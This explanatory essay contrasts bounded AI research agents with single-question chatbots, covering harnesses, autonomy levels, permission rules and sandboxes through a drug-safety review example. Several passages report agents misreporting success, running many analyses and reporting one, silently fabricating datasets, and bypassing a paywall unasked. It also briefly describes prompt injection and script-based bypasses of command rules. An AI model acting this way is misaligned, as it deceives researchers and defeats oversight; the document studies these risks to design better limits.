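# Bounded AI agents for staged research: how a human-directed assistant differs from a single-question chatbot

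## Language models, tools and research done in stages

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. On each pass, the model picks a next step, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or something stops it. A single-question chatbot takes one request and returns one answer. The same language model can be used in either. Question-answering chatbots were the usual form in 2023. Agents spread from late that year, after OpenAI gave developers a way to let its models call other programs. People now give agents jobs that last hours or days, including research. Writers still disagree about how to distinguish agents from chatbots. A "bounded" agent is, roughly, one that may choose its own steps but only within limits that a person has set.

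A researcher might want to know whether people who take a common drug suffer a rare side effect more often than people who do not. A chatbot can answer this in seconds, but answering it to the standard of a medical journal can take months and involves eight stages, from narrowing the question to submitting a paper.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide written for researchers, describes the cycle. The model takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats, until the draw yields a special token that marks the end or the text reaches its maximum length. After the words "The study found that",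 in Barolo's illustration, "participants" might have a probability of 8 per cent, "women" 6 and "men" 5, with thousands of less likely tokens behind them. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, writes the whole thing as one function,

p_θ : V^Fin → Δ(V),

which takes any finite sequence of tokens from the vocabulary V and gives back a probability distribution over V. The θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. However long an agent works, the model's part in it is this function, applied again and again.

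Because the software draws tokens at random, the same input can produce different outputs, as *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) points out. Two runs over the same articles may therefore sort a borderline one differently. Developers can lower a setting called temperature so that the software chooses the most likely tokens more often. The token probabilities come from training text, which ends at a certain date. OpenAI's page on one of its 2026 models, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists that date as April 30, 2026. The model has no information about a drug-safety study from that June unless someone supplies it.

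A single-question chatbot would answer the drug question in perhaps five paragraphs. It would explain what the drug does, sketch how it might cause the side effect, mention a few of the better-known studies and note that these disagree or are small. It would probably advise patients not to stop the drug without seeing a doctor. The answer may be correct, but one of its references may not exist, because a made-up citation that resembles thousands of real ones can also be a probable string of tokens. Barolo lists such fabrications among the known risks for researchers. The chatbot stops after giving its answer, without having searched a database or changed anything outside the conversation.

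### What the context holds

A model's context is the text it works from at any moment, and is the closest thing it has to a working memory. A single-question chatbot's context contains little more than the question and some standing instructions from the company. An agent's context also contains descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, every request the model has made to a tool and every result returned. MIDAS's *AI Agents*, a University of Michigan chapter for researchers, stresses that a model carries nothing from one step to the next except what is in its context. If the third step needs a finding from the first, a person or a program has to put it in the context.

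The context has a maximum size, called the context window. OpenAI lists 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, of which up to 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a million for a rival model from September 2026. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is around 2,500 pages, or 125 twenty-page articles at 8,000 tokens each. Journal pages are dense, so the actual number may be lower. A literature review can easily involve more articles than that.

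Models also recall information in the context window less accurately as it fills. Anthropic's 2025 post *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this "context rot" and reports that it affects every model, though some decline more gently than others. When the window is nearly full, the usual remedy is compaction, in which the software replaces older material with a summary so that the agent can continue. Anthropic tells developers that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. For example, a researcher's morning instruction to leave out studies in children may be gone by the afternoon. Anthropic therefore recommends keeping lasting rules in a separate file that the software inserts with every request. Agents can also write notes to a file and load them again later.

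### Tool calls and the harness

The function above cannot open a database. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own." It can only produce text in an agreed format that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as "search" with the names of the drug and the side effect as the query. This text is a tool call. Other code recognises it, runs the search and adds the result to the context, where it influences the tokens that follow. The format is the same for a harmless search as for a payment. The model cannot see how a tool works inside. It gets a description beforehand and a result afterwards, so its only evidence that an email was sent is the text the email tool returned.

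The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, supplies the tools and enforces permissions. Liu gives the popular formula: agent = model + harness. Some engineers call part of this layer a scaffold, though *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds that the two overlap in practice. De Macedo's *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives a stricter definition with four conditions. A harness must run a loop, since otherwise the system answers once and stops. It must also give the model tools to observe and change something outside itself, manage what enters and leaves the context, and include at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Without that control, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reports having done.

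Permissions are one such control. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives as examples a list of commands that need a person's approval and a list of folders the agent may write to. It also notes that developers increasingly train models with a particular harness in place. The harness then becomes part of how the agent behaves, and the same model may act differently in another one.

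*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats the single-question chatbot as the limiting case of an agent, with one call to the model and no outside action. Few products still fit that description, so the term now describes a way of using a model more than a kind of product. As Liu remarks, most readers have already used a harness, because the ChatGPT and Claude apps come with web search, code execution and stored memory.

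### One turn of the loop

Suppose the drug study has reached the literature search. The context holds the question, the study plan, the tool descriptions and a record that one database has already returned 1,214 articles. The model generates a tool call to send the planned query to a second database. The harness checks that the agent has permission to use this tool, runs the search and adds the result, zero articles, to the context.

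A fixed script would log the zero and move on. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from scripts and single model calls by their ability to revise their behaviour as observations change. On the agent's next pass, the zero is part of the state. The model may now generate a request for the database's help page, which shows that the database expects search terms in another format. On the pass after that, it may generate a corrected query, which finds 860 articles. Nobody planned those two steps beforehand. This flexibility is the reason for using an agent, but it also means that the researcher cannot list in advance everything the agent will do.

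Anthropic calls one such pass a turn. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, uses the word more broadly for everything between a person's request and the final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic gives the example of a request to fix a program's failing tests, which takes four turns in its sense of the word. First the agent runs the tests and gets three failures, then it opens two files, then it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and finally it reports that all three tests pass.

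The loop normally ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. The harness can end it sooner, at a cap on turns or spending. With a two-turn cap, the agent in Anthropic's example would have stopped before it edited anything. A final message is weak evidence that the work is complete. De Macedo describes agents that hit an obstacle and report a success that never happened, and wants ordinary code to check what actually happened instead of relying on the model's report. A refused permission does not end the loop. The harness returns the refusal as the result of the tool call, and according to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

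### Why research comes in stages

If no one intervened, the loop could run from the drug question to a finished manuscript in one chain of tool calls. But researchers were dividing projects into stages long before they had agents. A stage is a part of a project that ends in a product someone can inspect, such as a protocol or a dataset.

Research is done in stages partly because later stages depend on earlier ones, since nobody can screen articles that the search has not yet found. The order also guards against bias. A team that chooses which studies to include after seeing which ones favour a drug can bias the result without meaning to, so it writes down its criteria before looking at the findings. Mistakes in early stages also affect later ones. Liu observes that a wrong lemma in a long mathematical proof wastes all the work built on it. A wrong number in a dataset does the same to an analysis,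 but is harder to notice because the analysis will still run.

MIDAS describes the stages of a systematic review, a study that gathers all the research on a question by a fixed method. In its example, on community programmes against food insecurity, the researcher searches three databases, reads a few hundred abstracts against the criteria, fetches the full text of those that pass, and copies each study's design, sample size and outcomes into a spreadsheet. The process takes weeks. Laboratory and computational work has other stages. Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, part of an engineering handbook at Harvard, describes a sequence from literature review through hypothesis, method design, coding and analysis to drafting. The sequence can return from analysis to hypothesis, so a project may repeat stages. In both guides, a person reviews the output of each stage before the next begins.

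Working in stages also suits a language model's context window. A spreadsheet with forty rows takes up far less of the window than the forty articles behind it, so the analysis can start with just the protocol and the spreadsheet, leaving the window nearly empty. But anything the spreadsheet left out is then unavailable to the model.

### The drug study from question to submission

This project is larger than it looks because the side effect is rare. If the drug harms one user in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people will find no cases about three times out of four, so finding none proves very little. The researcher has to pool many studies, find medical records on hundreds of thousands of patients, or do both.

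| Stage | Work | What it hands to the next stage | Step the agent could take outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Settle which patients, which doses and what counts as the side effect | A question precise enough to test | |
| Protocol | Fix the databases, inclusion criteria and method of analysis in advance | A written protocol | Register the protocol publicly |
| Search | Run the queries | A list of articles and data sources, with queries and dates | Accept a data-use agreement; buy a dataset |
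| Screening | Compare each article with the criteria | The included studies, and a reason for each exclusion | |
| Data extraction | Copy out numbers of patients and cases | A dataset | Email authors about missing numbers |
| Analysis | Combine the numbers | An estimate of the risk, its uncertainty and the code | |
| Draft | Write up the methods and findings | A manuscript | |
| Submission | Prepare the files and forms a journal requires | A paper under review | Submit the paper |

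Most of this work stays in the researcher's own folders, but the steps in the last column reach other people. A public registry lets anyone see what the team planned and when. A data-use agreement is a contract in which the holder of patient records sets out what the recipient may do with them. The dataset costs money, the emails go to strangers, and the submission goes to an editor. Given the right tools and accounts, the agent could take any of these steps with one more tool call, in the same format as the search that returned zero articles.

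In each case the agent would be acting for the researcher, who is its principal. The researcher's name is on the protocol, their budget pays for the data, and the authors would reply to them.

A checkpoint is a point where the harness holds back the next tool call until a person approves, changes or stops the work. At the end of the protocol stage, for example, the researcher might remove one database from the draft and tighten the definition of the side effect before letting the search begin. A checkpoint can also come before a single tool call, such as one that would email an author.

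## How an agent differs from a chatbot that answers one question

A single-question chatbot has no email tool, so it can only draft a message to an author for the researcher to send or delete, and it needs no checkpoint to stop it from sending one. People usually notice this difference in tools first. An agent also differs from a chatbot in who chooses the next step, whether anything carries over between steps, whether the system works towards a goal over time, and what makes it stop. A product can have some of these features without the others, so it helps to test for each one separately.

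### Five tests

One difference between an agent and a chatbot is who chooses the next step. A person using a chatbot chooses it by typing the next question, while a programmer writing a script chooses every step beforehand. In an agent, the model chooses during the work, as it did in the drug study after a search found no articles. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* makes the same distinction. It excludes applications that contain a language model but do not use it to control the order of the work, and its first example is "simple chatbots".

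The system's tools determine whether it acts outside the conversation. OpenAI's guide separates data tools, which search the web or read documents, from action tools, which send messages or change records. Searching a database for articles on the drug doesn't change the database, though whoever runs it receives the search terms. Registering the protocol creates a public record.

State is the record of earlier work that the next step can use. A single-question chatbot has no next step, so it carries nothing forward. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, describe a biology research system that keeps a summary of its objective, current hypothesis, discoveries and datasets, and updates it after every cycle of work. They prefer this to giving the model the whole log, in which failed attempts and tangents make the important findings hard to spot.

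Pursuing a goal over time is harder to define. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 products, sets the threshold at three or more tool calls made without help, on a task that the user describes only in general terms. "Find out whether this drug causes the side effect" would qualify, but "search this database for these six words" is too specific. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) uses research as its example. ChatGPT alone would not count as agentic, but a system that took one broad query and then found papers, filtered them and summarised the findings would.

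Last, there is the question of when the system stops. An agent could always do one more search, so something has to determine when it has done enough. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), stopping is one of just three actions open to the model:

A = {web_search, web_fetch, stop}.

Weidener and colleagues built a system that stops when its planning component proposes no further steps or when it reaches a cap on the number of cycles. Within that cap, the amount of research depends on when a model judges the question to be settled.

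### Competing definitions

People argued about the word "agent" long before language models. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces its use in AI research to a 1973 paper and quotes Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 warning that it might become "a noise term". In the 2024 blog post *Building effective agents*, Willison complains that most people who use the word seem to assume everyone else shares their definition.

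The broadest definitions of an agent include ordinary chatbots. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) starts from the definition in Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, that an agent is anything that acts effectively to achieve goals. The models behind today's chatbots qualify by that standard. The paper also distinguishes a narrower sense, "agent-for", meaning a system that serves someone else's purpose, much as an agent serves a principal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) counts as an agent any software that contains an AI model and takes actions in some environment. One of its examples is a chatbot that passes medical questions to a specialised system, and it calls both agents.

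AI companies use narrower definitions. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines an agent as a system in which the model directs its own process and tool use. If the model and tools follow "predefined code paths", Anthropic calls the system a workflow. OpenAI has published several definitions. Its practical guide describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". In *Building agents*, a course for developers, OpenAI requires instructions, guardrails and tools for taking action, and says developers "can't really" call a system an agent if it only answers questions. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* adds planning and the ability to adapt during a task.

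The strictest definitions come from researchers who had to classify real systems. Bent requires that an agent, at minimum, make a lasting, measurable change to its environment, pursue a goal through several planned steps, and keep a record of its situation that persists between interactions. Staufer and colleagues require write access to a computer, freedom to choose among tools, some autonomy, and the ability to handle more than one narrow task.

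These differences affect how actual systems are classified. Suppose a script has a model personalise an email to each author on a list and then sends them all. OpenAI's developer course would count this as an agent because it is connected to other systems and acts on the user's input. OpenAI's practical guide would not, because the model does not control the order of the work, and Anthropic would call it a workflow. A tool that searches and reads for an hour but cannot write anything outside its own report is an agent under Anthropic's definition. It also fits OpenAI's own usage, since OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025) calls that company's version "a research agent". On a strict reading, it fails the tests set by Bent and by Staufer and colleagues because it does not change its surroundings.

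For research, it seems most useful to define an agent as a system that chooses its own steps, and to treat write access as a separate question. An agent that can only read can still discard an important study before anyone has looked at it.

### Five hard cases

| Case | Who chooses the next step | Can it change things outside? | What carries over | Whose goal-seeking | What ends the work | Result |
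|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that runs one web search | The model or the software, once | No | The search results | Hardly any | The answer | Chatbot with a tool |
| Forty-turn conversation | The person | No | The conversation | The person's | The person stops asking | Chatbot |
| Fixed pipeline | The programmer | If the programmer included such a step | Whatever the code passes on | The programmer's | The last step | Workflow |
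| Deep-research tool | The model | Usually not | Plan, notes and sources | The system's | The model, or a limit | Agent that mostly reads |
| System with two modes | The model, with a person redirecting it at any pauses | Depends on its tools | A running summary | The system's | A pause, a finished plan or a cap | Agent in both modes |

A chatbot that runs one web search is close to the boundary between a chatbot and an agent. Staufer and colleagues leave such products out of their browser-agent category because they mainly retrieve and summarise. The classification depends on whether the model can do anything with the results except answer. Software that always runs one search and then writes the reply is a very short fixed pipeline, but if the model can look at poor results and search again, the system is a small agent, even when one search is enough.

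A forty-turn conversation with a chatbot is a long project that accumulates state and may have a goal, but the person directs it. If the researcher asks for search terms, reads them, asks for a narrower set and then runs the search by hand, the chatbot has answered forty single questions. If request twenty-three is "now run the whole search yourself", the system may work as an agent for that turn and go back to being a chatbot at turn twenty-four. Directing each step does not make the result sound. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) describes an analyst who adjusts an estimate with an AI's help, believes that each change improves the analysis, and presents the last version as a methodological refinement. The analyst saw every version, but such prompting leaves no auditable record by default, so a reader cannot tell how many came before the last one.

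In a fixed pipeline, a model can make many decisions without ever choosing what to do next. The two databases in the drug study returned 2,074 articles in total, including any duplicates. A script could send each abstract to a model, ask whether to include or exclude the article, and save the replies. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks like this because they are more predictable than agents. A predictable script can still cause harm, for example by emailing every author each time it runs. Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents is also unclear in places. It classifies a system as a workflow when a central model divides up the task and assigns the parts, even though the programmer has not fixed those parts in advance.

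From outside, a deep-research tool looks like a single-question chatbot with a very slow answer. One request goes in and one report comes out. In between runs the same kind of loop as in the drug study's literature search, which *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) writes as two equations, with t numbering the steps:

a_t = π(s_{t−1}),  s_t = U(s_{t−1}, a_t, o_t).

Here a is the action (planning, searching, reading, analysing or synthesising), o is its output, and s is the state, which holds the plan, the evidence and any intermediate notes. The function π chooses the action, and U updates the state. A chatbot that looks something up typically puts what it finds straight into the answer. ChatGPT's deep research tool is an agent with rather tight limits. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can edit the research plan before work begins and interrupt at any time, and the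 tool only reads from connected apps such as Google Drive.

The biology system offers the same model and tools in two modes. In the semi-autonomous mode, it pauses for a person when, for example, findings contradict each other on the main hypothesis, the question is ambiguous, or the possible next steps lead in incompatible directions. It runs for at most five cycles by default. In the fully autonomous mode, it has no such checkpoints and runs for at most twenty cycles by default. It is an agent in both modes, so a researcher cannot tell from that word alone how often the system will consult them. Even the semi-autonomous mode does not guarantee a consultation, because another model decides after each cycle whether to pause.

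### What changes for the user

A person using a single-question chatbot can inspect everything it has produced before any of it has an effect. A wrong dose in the answer stays on the screen until somebody copies it into a protocol. Staufer and colleagues write that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they read, whereas agents can cause it directly. If an agent emails forty authors about missing numbers and mixes up two of their studies, the researcher may learn of the mistake from a reply.

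Most of what an agent does before a person inspects its work is less visible than an email, and there can be a lot of it. Weidener and colleagues report that Kosmos, another research system, works for up to 12 hours at a time, running an average of 42,000 lines of code and analysing 1,500 papers. A person then receives a report. In the drug study, a draft might list 38 included studies without showing that the agent left out the largest study because it could not open the file.

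An agent can also try many methods and report one. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration and told it to analyse the data rigorously, but didn't ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, seeing the results before starting the next round, then chose one of the hundred models to report.

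In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results. By the end, their reported estimates differed by an average of 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Human teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data differed by 2.8 points. The agents still differed by 0.8 points when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection to people's attitudes.

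Reviewers could rarely tell that anything was wrong. Miao and colleagues ran the experiment on four questions, including coffee and health, and an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses. People with doctoral-level training in statistics checked 40 of them, and a majority of these reviewers passed 31. In a sense they were right, because each analysis was defensible on its own. The problem lay in the other ninety-nine analyses, which the reviewers did not see.

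The experiment does not measure how often agents do this unprompted, because the researchers planted the beliefs and required a hundred models. The human teams did it too. But a person who tries a hundred models knows about all of them, while someone who receives an agent's report may know about only one. Each of these analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so running another hundred is affordable.

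Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found that two open-source systems that write entire research papers left out details of their methods without being set up to do so. The researchers gave both systems a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, which they had invented so that the models could not have seen it in training. Both systems sometimes made up their own datasets, or used only part of the data supplied, without saying so in the paper. Both also tended to select experiments for the paper by their scores on the test data, which makes a method look better than it is. The researchers then had a language model try to detect such flaws. It was right 51 per cent of the time when it had only the paper, which is close to guessing, and 74 per cent when it also had the logs and code.

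*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), however, found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in two projects that agents had carried out. Two projects is a small sample, and the reviewers reached their conclusion by reading every model call and all the code, which most people who receive a report will not do.

Citations are only a limited help in judging whether a report is accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested reports from 14 models and found that the links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest point for every provider. Accuracy fell as the systems searched more, even though the links looked as good as before. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors through one system in which a main agent coordinates several helpers. The main agent introduced 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports, so a researcher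 who checked only the helpers' notes would have missed most of them.

Some developers expose more of the process. ChatGPT's deep-research reports include a list of sources and an activity history. *SearchSwarm* (2026) instructs its agent to compare the remaining candidate answers and explain why it rejected each one it did not choose, since the reader will not have seen its tool calls. But Staufer and colleagues found detailed records of actions, with the model's visible reasoning, in only 10 of the 30 products they studied.

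### Is it only a difference of degree?

A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that chatbots and agents are two kinds of system. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) treats "agenticness" as a spectrum, and Bent quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng on the "gray zone" between prompting a model once and running an autonomous agent. Autonomy also varies within a single product. Staufer and colleagues place regular chat at the lowest of five levels of autonomy, and deep research in the same product between the third and the fifth. If successive updates take a chatbot from one search to three and then to fifty, no single update clearly makes it an agent.

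The objection is right about products, and it is a good reason not to argue for long over the label, but it is less convincing about particular occasions. We can usually say definitely whether a person saw the email before it went out, or whether the researcher picked the statistical model or the software picked it and told them afterwards, even when "is this an agent?" has no definite answer. Bent similarly combines a threshold with degrees, grading systems on five dimensions only after they meet minimum requirements, which simple chatbots typically do not.

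The terms "agent" and "single-question chatbot" describe a particular run of a system better than they describe a product. OpenAI's practical guide contains an unintended example, sample code that starts an "agent" and asks it for the capital of the USA. The agent is a single-question chatbot in that run, but it would not be if it had the right tools and a different question.

Users find this difference hard to track. Staufer and colleagues note that ChatGPT Agent both answers questions and acts on websites through one chat window, so people may not anticipate which requests will have effects outside the chat. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from the agent. Some also hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go, which the researchers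 called "prompt gambling".

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The tests sort systems by how they work, but a system that only produces text can still cost someone money. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the site's chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the bereavement fare retroactively. Moffatt booked at the ordinary price and later learned from employees that Air Canada did not allow retroactive applications. DWW's *BC tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice* adds that the chatbot's answer linked to a page on the same website that contradicted it.

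The tribunal ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. It found that the airline owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot, had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and was liable for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for the difference between the two fares. According to McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. Business Law Today explains that the link to the correct policy did not excuse the airline either, because the tribunal did not expect customers to check one part of a website against another.

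McMillan notes that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all, and a tribunal's ruling carries less weight than a court's. Still, the case shows that a person can have the chance to inspect an answer and not catch what is wrong with it. On the facts reported, the chatbot chose no steps and bought no ticket. Moffatt had the answer on the screen before spending anything, with the correct rule one click away, and still missed the mistake.

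The closest parallel in the drug study would be a chatbot on the project's website that answers patients' questions. If it wrongly told a patient that the drug was safe to combine with another, the team could hardly defend itself by saying that the chatbot only produced text. A researcher who copies a chatbot's wrong figure into the protocol differs from Moffatt because the protocol carries the researcher's name and other people will rely on it.

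## What it means for an agent's autonomy to be bounded

Bounding an agent's autonomy means setting limits on its task, resources, access and authority. The researcher has to decide how much freedom to give it. In the drug study, they could approve every database query, or hand over the question and read only the finished manuscript. The idea of bounded autonomy has become popular in business. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) notes that the database company MongoDB, among others, recommends it to developers, but says such advice rarely specifies how software should enforce the limits.

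### Autonomy and capability

An agent's autonomy is how far it works without involving its user, whereas its capability is how well it performs a task. The two often rise together because people give more freedom to systems that make fewer mistakes, but they don't have to. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Feng and colleagues, treats autonomy as a design choice that developers can make separately from the choice of model and tools. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A limited agent can have a lot, as in the essay's example of one that has only a calculator and does sums in the background all day, unsupervised. That agent could do little harm, but a model that often misreads tables would have too much autonomy if it extracted the drug study's data overnight and the analysis began before anyone had checked them.

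*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes an "Allowed Autonomy Level", which records what an organisation authorises an agent to do, regardless of what the agent is technically able to do. The level should never exceed the accountability the organisation is prepared to accept. For example, an agent should not exclude studies on its own if the researcher would not defend an exclusion they hadn't seen to a journal editor.

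Autonomy is hard to measure separately from capability. Lassiter and Bent note that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent completes tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest a test in which the agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person begins granting approvals, then giving advice, and so on until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. An agent designed to stop and ask would fail the first round, so the test does reflect design choices. But an agent too weak to finish alone would also fail that round, and the two could receive the same level.

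### Five levels, from operator to observer

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace scales of this kind to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale in the 1970s for the remote control of undersea equipment. It ranged from a human doing everything to a computer acting on its own and ignoring the human. Feng and colleagues use five levels and name each after the role it leaves to the user. They illustrate all five with a request for research on generative AI, and the differences are clear when the agent reaches an article behind a paywall.

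| Level and role | What the person does | What happens at the paywall | Problem left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request | The person meets it while browsing | Where the person's long-term planning ends and the agent's short-term planning begins |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over any of them | The agent reports it, and the person decides whether to get the article | How to divide tasks well and hand them back and forth |
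| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent leads | The agent asks for login details | When to consult the person, and how to handle one change that forces many others |
| 4. Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off certain actions | The agent asks for login details where a site needs them, and skips other articles it cannot open | How to keep approval from becoming automatic, and how the agent can recognise a consequential action |
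| 5. Observer | Reads the log and can only switch the agent off | The agent finds a way round it and asks nobody | What kind of monitoring would show the person in time that they should use the switch |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent leads in both. In the essay's example, a level-3 agent might ask what the final report should contain, while a level-4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. In the drug study, some articles will group the side effect with several others. A level-3 agent would ask the researcher what to do with those articles. A level-4 agent would decide by itself, unless the researcher had listed that choice as needing approval.

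The gap between levels 4 and 5 can also be small in practice. Feng and colleagues point out that the risks are similar if a level-4 agent needs only a simple approval to do what a level-5 agent does alone. They think level 5 may be justified in a closed simulation, or where the material is so complex that human intervention makes the result worse.

The levels describe how much a person takes part, but not what the agent can do between that person's interventions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, therefore separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions open to it. Course slides from UT Austin reduce permission systems to two similar questions: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?"

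### Five kinds of bound

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires the user and the model to agree on which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much time, money, data and access it may use, and when it must pause. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved account. Before booking anything, the assistant lists the flights and a hotel near Canary Wharf, proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, neither of which the user had mentioned, and asks whether this is right. A research project needs five kinds of limits.

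A bounded task has a stopping condition that someone can check. "Find the studies on this drug" has no such condition, because there is always another database to search. A researcher could instead tell the agent to run the protocol's queries in two named databases, remove duplicates and stop when the list is complete. IMDA notes that detailed instructions like these leave an agent fewer decisions than an instruction to use its own judgement.

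The researcher can limit the agent's time and spending. For the literature search, the limits might be $40 of model use and a deadline of 6 p.m. on Friday. OpenAI requires a shutdown timer in every scope, after which the agent takes no action until someone confirms a new one.

Limits on tools and data determine what the agent can read and what it can change. The literature search needs read access to the two databases and the project folder, write access to one subfolder, and no access to email or patient records. Such limits are much harder to set for an agent that operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, because its browser could reach email, online shops and a journal's submission page.

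Authority is permission to act in someone's name, and an agent can have a tool without having the authority to use it freely. During data extraction, for example, the agent needs email to ask study authors for missing numbers. The researcher might let it draft messages freely, require approval before it sends each one, and forbid it to accept data-use agreements. Requiring approval determines who decides on an action, but as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, it doesn't affect whether the action can be undone.

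The remaining limit is on changing the goal. Suppose the agent finds that nine studies report the side effect, while sixty report a milder one. Switching to the milder one would give a much firmer answer, but to a different question. The researcher could let the agent reword a query whenever a search fails, but require it to stop and propose any change to the definition of the side effect. Likewise, under OpenAI's rule, if a broader scope would substantially improve the results, the agent should tell the user and seek approval, even when going ahead seems to be in the user's interest.

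### Limits in words and limits in software

A researcher can state a limit in the model's instructions, such as "Do not email anyone," or enforce it through software, such as by leaving out the email tool. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that written instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows. A stated limit can disappear when the software running the agent condenses its context, and agents sometimes exceed limits that are still there. The agent may also read a web page on which someone has planted an instruction for it to follow, an attack called prompt injection.

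The *Model Spec* is a stated limit, since it works by training the model. But OpenAI recommends keeping the agreed scope as a record that the platform can enforce, with fields for the allowed tools, the constraints on them, the latest time and the maximum cost, plus a free-text field for everything else. In the drug study, the $40, the Friday deadline and the list of databases would fit the structured fields, while the definition of the side effect would go into the free text. Limits on the task and the goal depend mostly on words, because code that can track spending can't easily tell whether a new definition changes the question. Software can still help a little, for example by blocking edits to the protocol file so that the results can be compared with a fixed text.

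Some enforced limits are stronger than others. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys research systems and commercial products that let users restrict an agent's tools, networks, working environment or code repositories. Checks inside the application are the easiest to get past, because a bug or prompt injection can defeat them. A check in the operating system applies to any program the agent starts.

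### Permission rules, sandboxes and spending caps

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets a tool call run, an ask rule holds it until the user answers, and a deny rule blocks it. The software checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides, however specific the others are. If a researcher denies edits to the project folder but allows edits to its search subfolder, edits to the subfolder are still blocked. Denying an entire tool removes it from the model's context.

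*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar pattern in which a person reviews only the actions that no deny or allow rule covers. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. In the drug study, the agent might search databases freely, ask before emailing authors, and never buy anything. If the agent asks too often, the researcher may develop approval fatigue and click "approve" without reading. If it asks too rarely, it may cause harm that can't be undone.

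Rules about commands are weak because they match text. A rule against "git push", a command that uploads files to a shared repository, does not block the same command with an extra option in the middle. A rule against reading the patient records blocks Claude Code's own file tools and the usual commands for displaying a file, but not a Python script that opens the file. Anthropic warns that a command rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold.

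A sandbox is a set of restrictions that the operating system places on a running program. Under Anthropic's default settings, sandboxed commands and any programs they start, including that Python script, can write only to the working folder. Their network traffic has to pass through another program, which lets it reach only approved sites. But they can read almost the whole computer, including patient records in a different folder, until the user denies access to them. Anthropic cautions that any setup with outgoing network access can leak data that the agent can read. A sandbox also doesn't change what the software sends to the model, which matters if the data-use agreement forbids sharing the records with another company.

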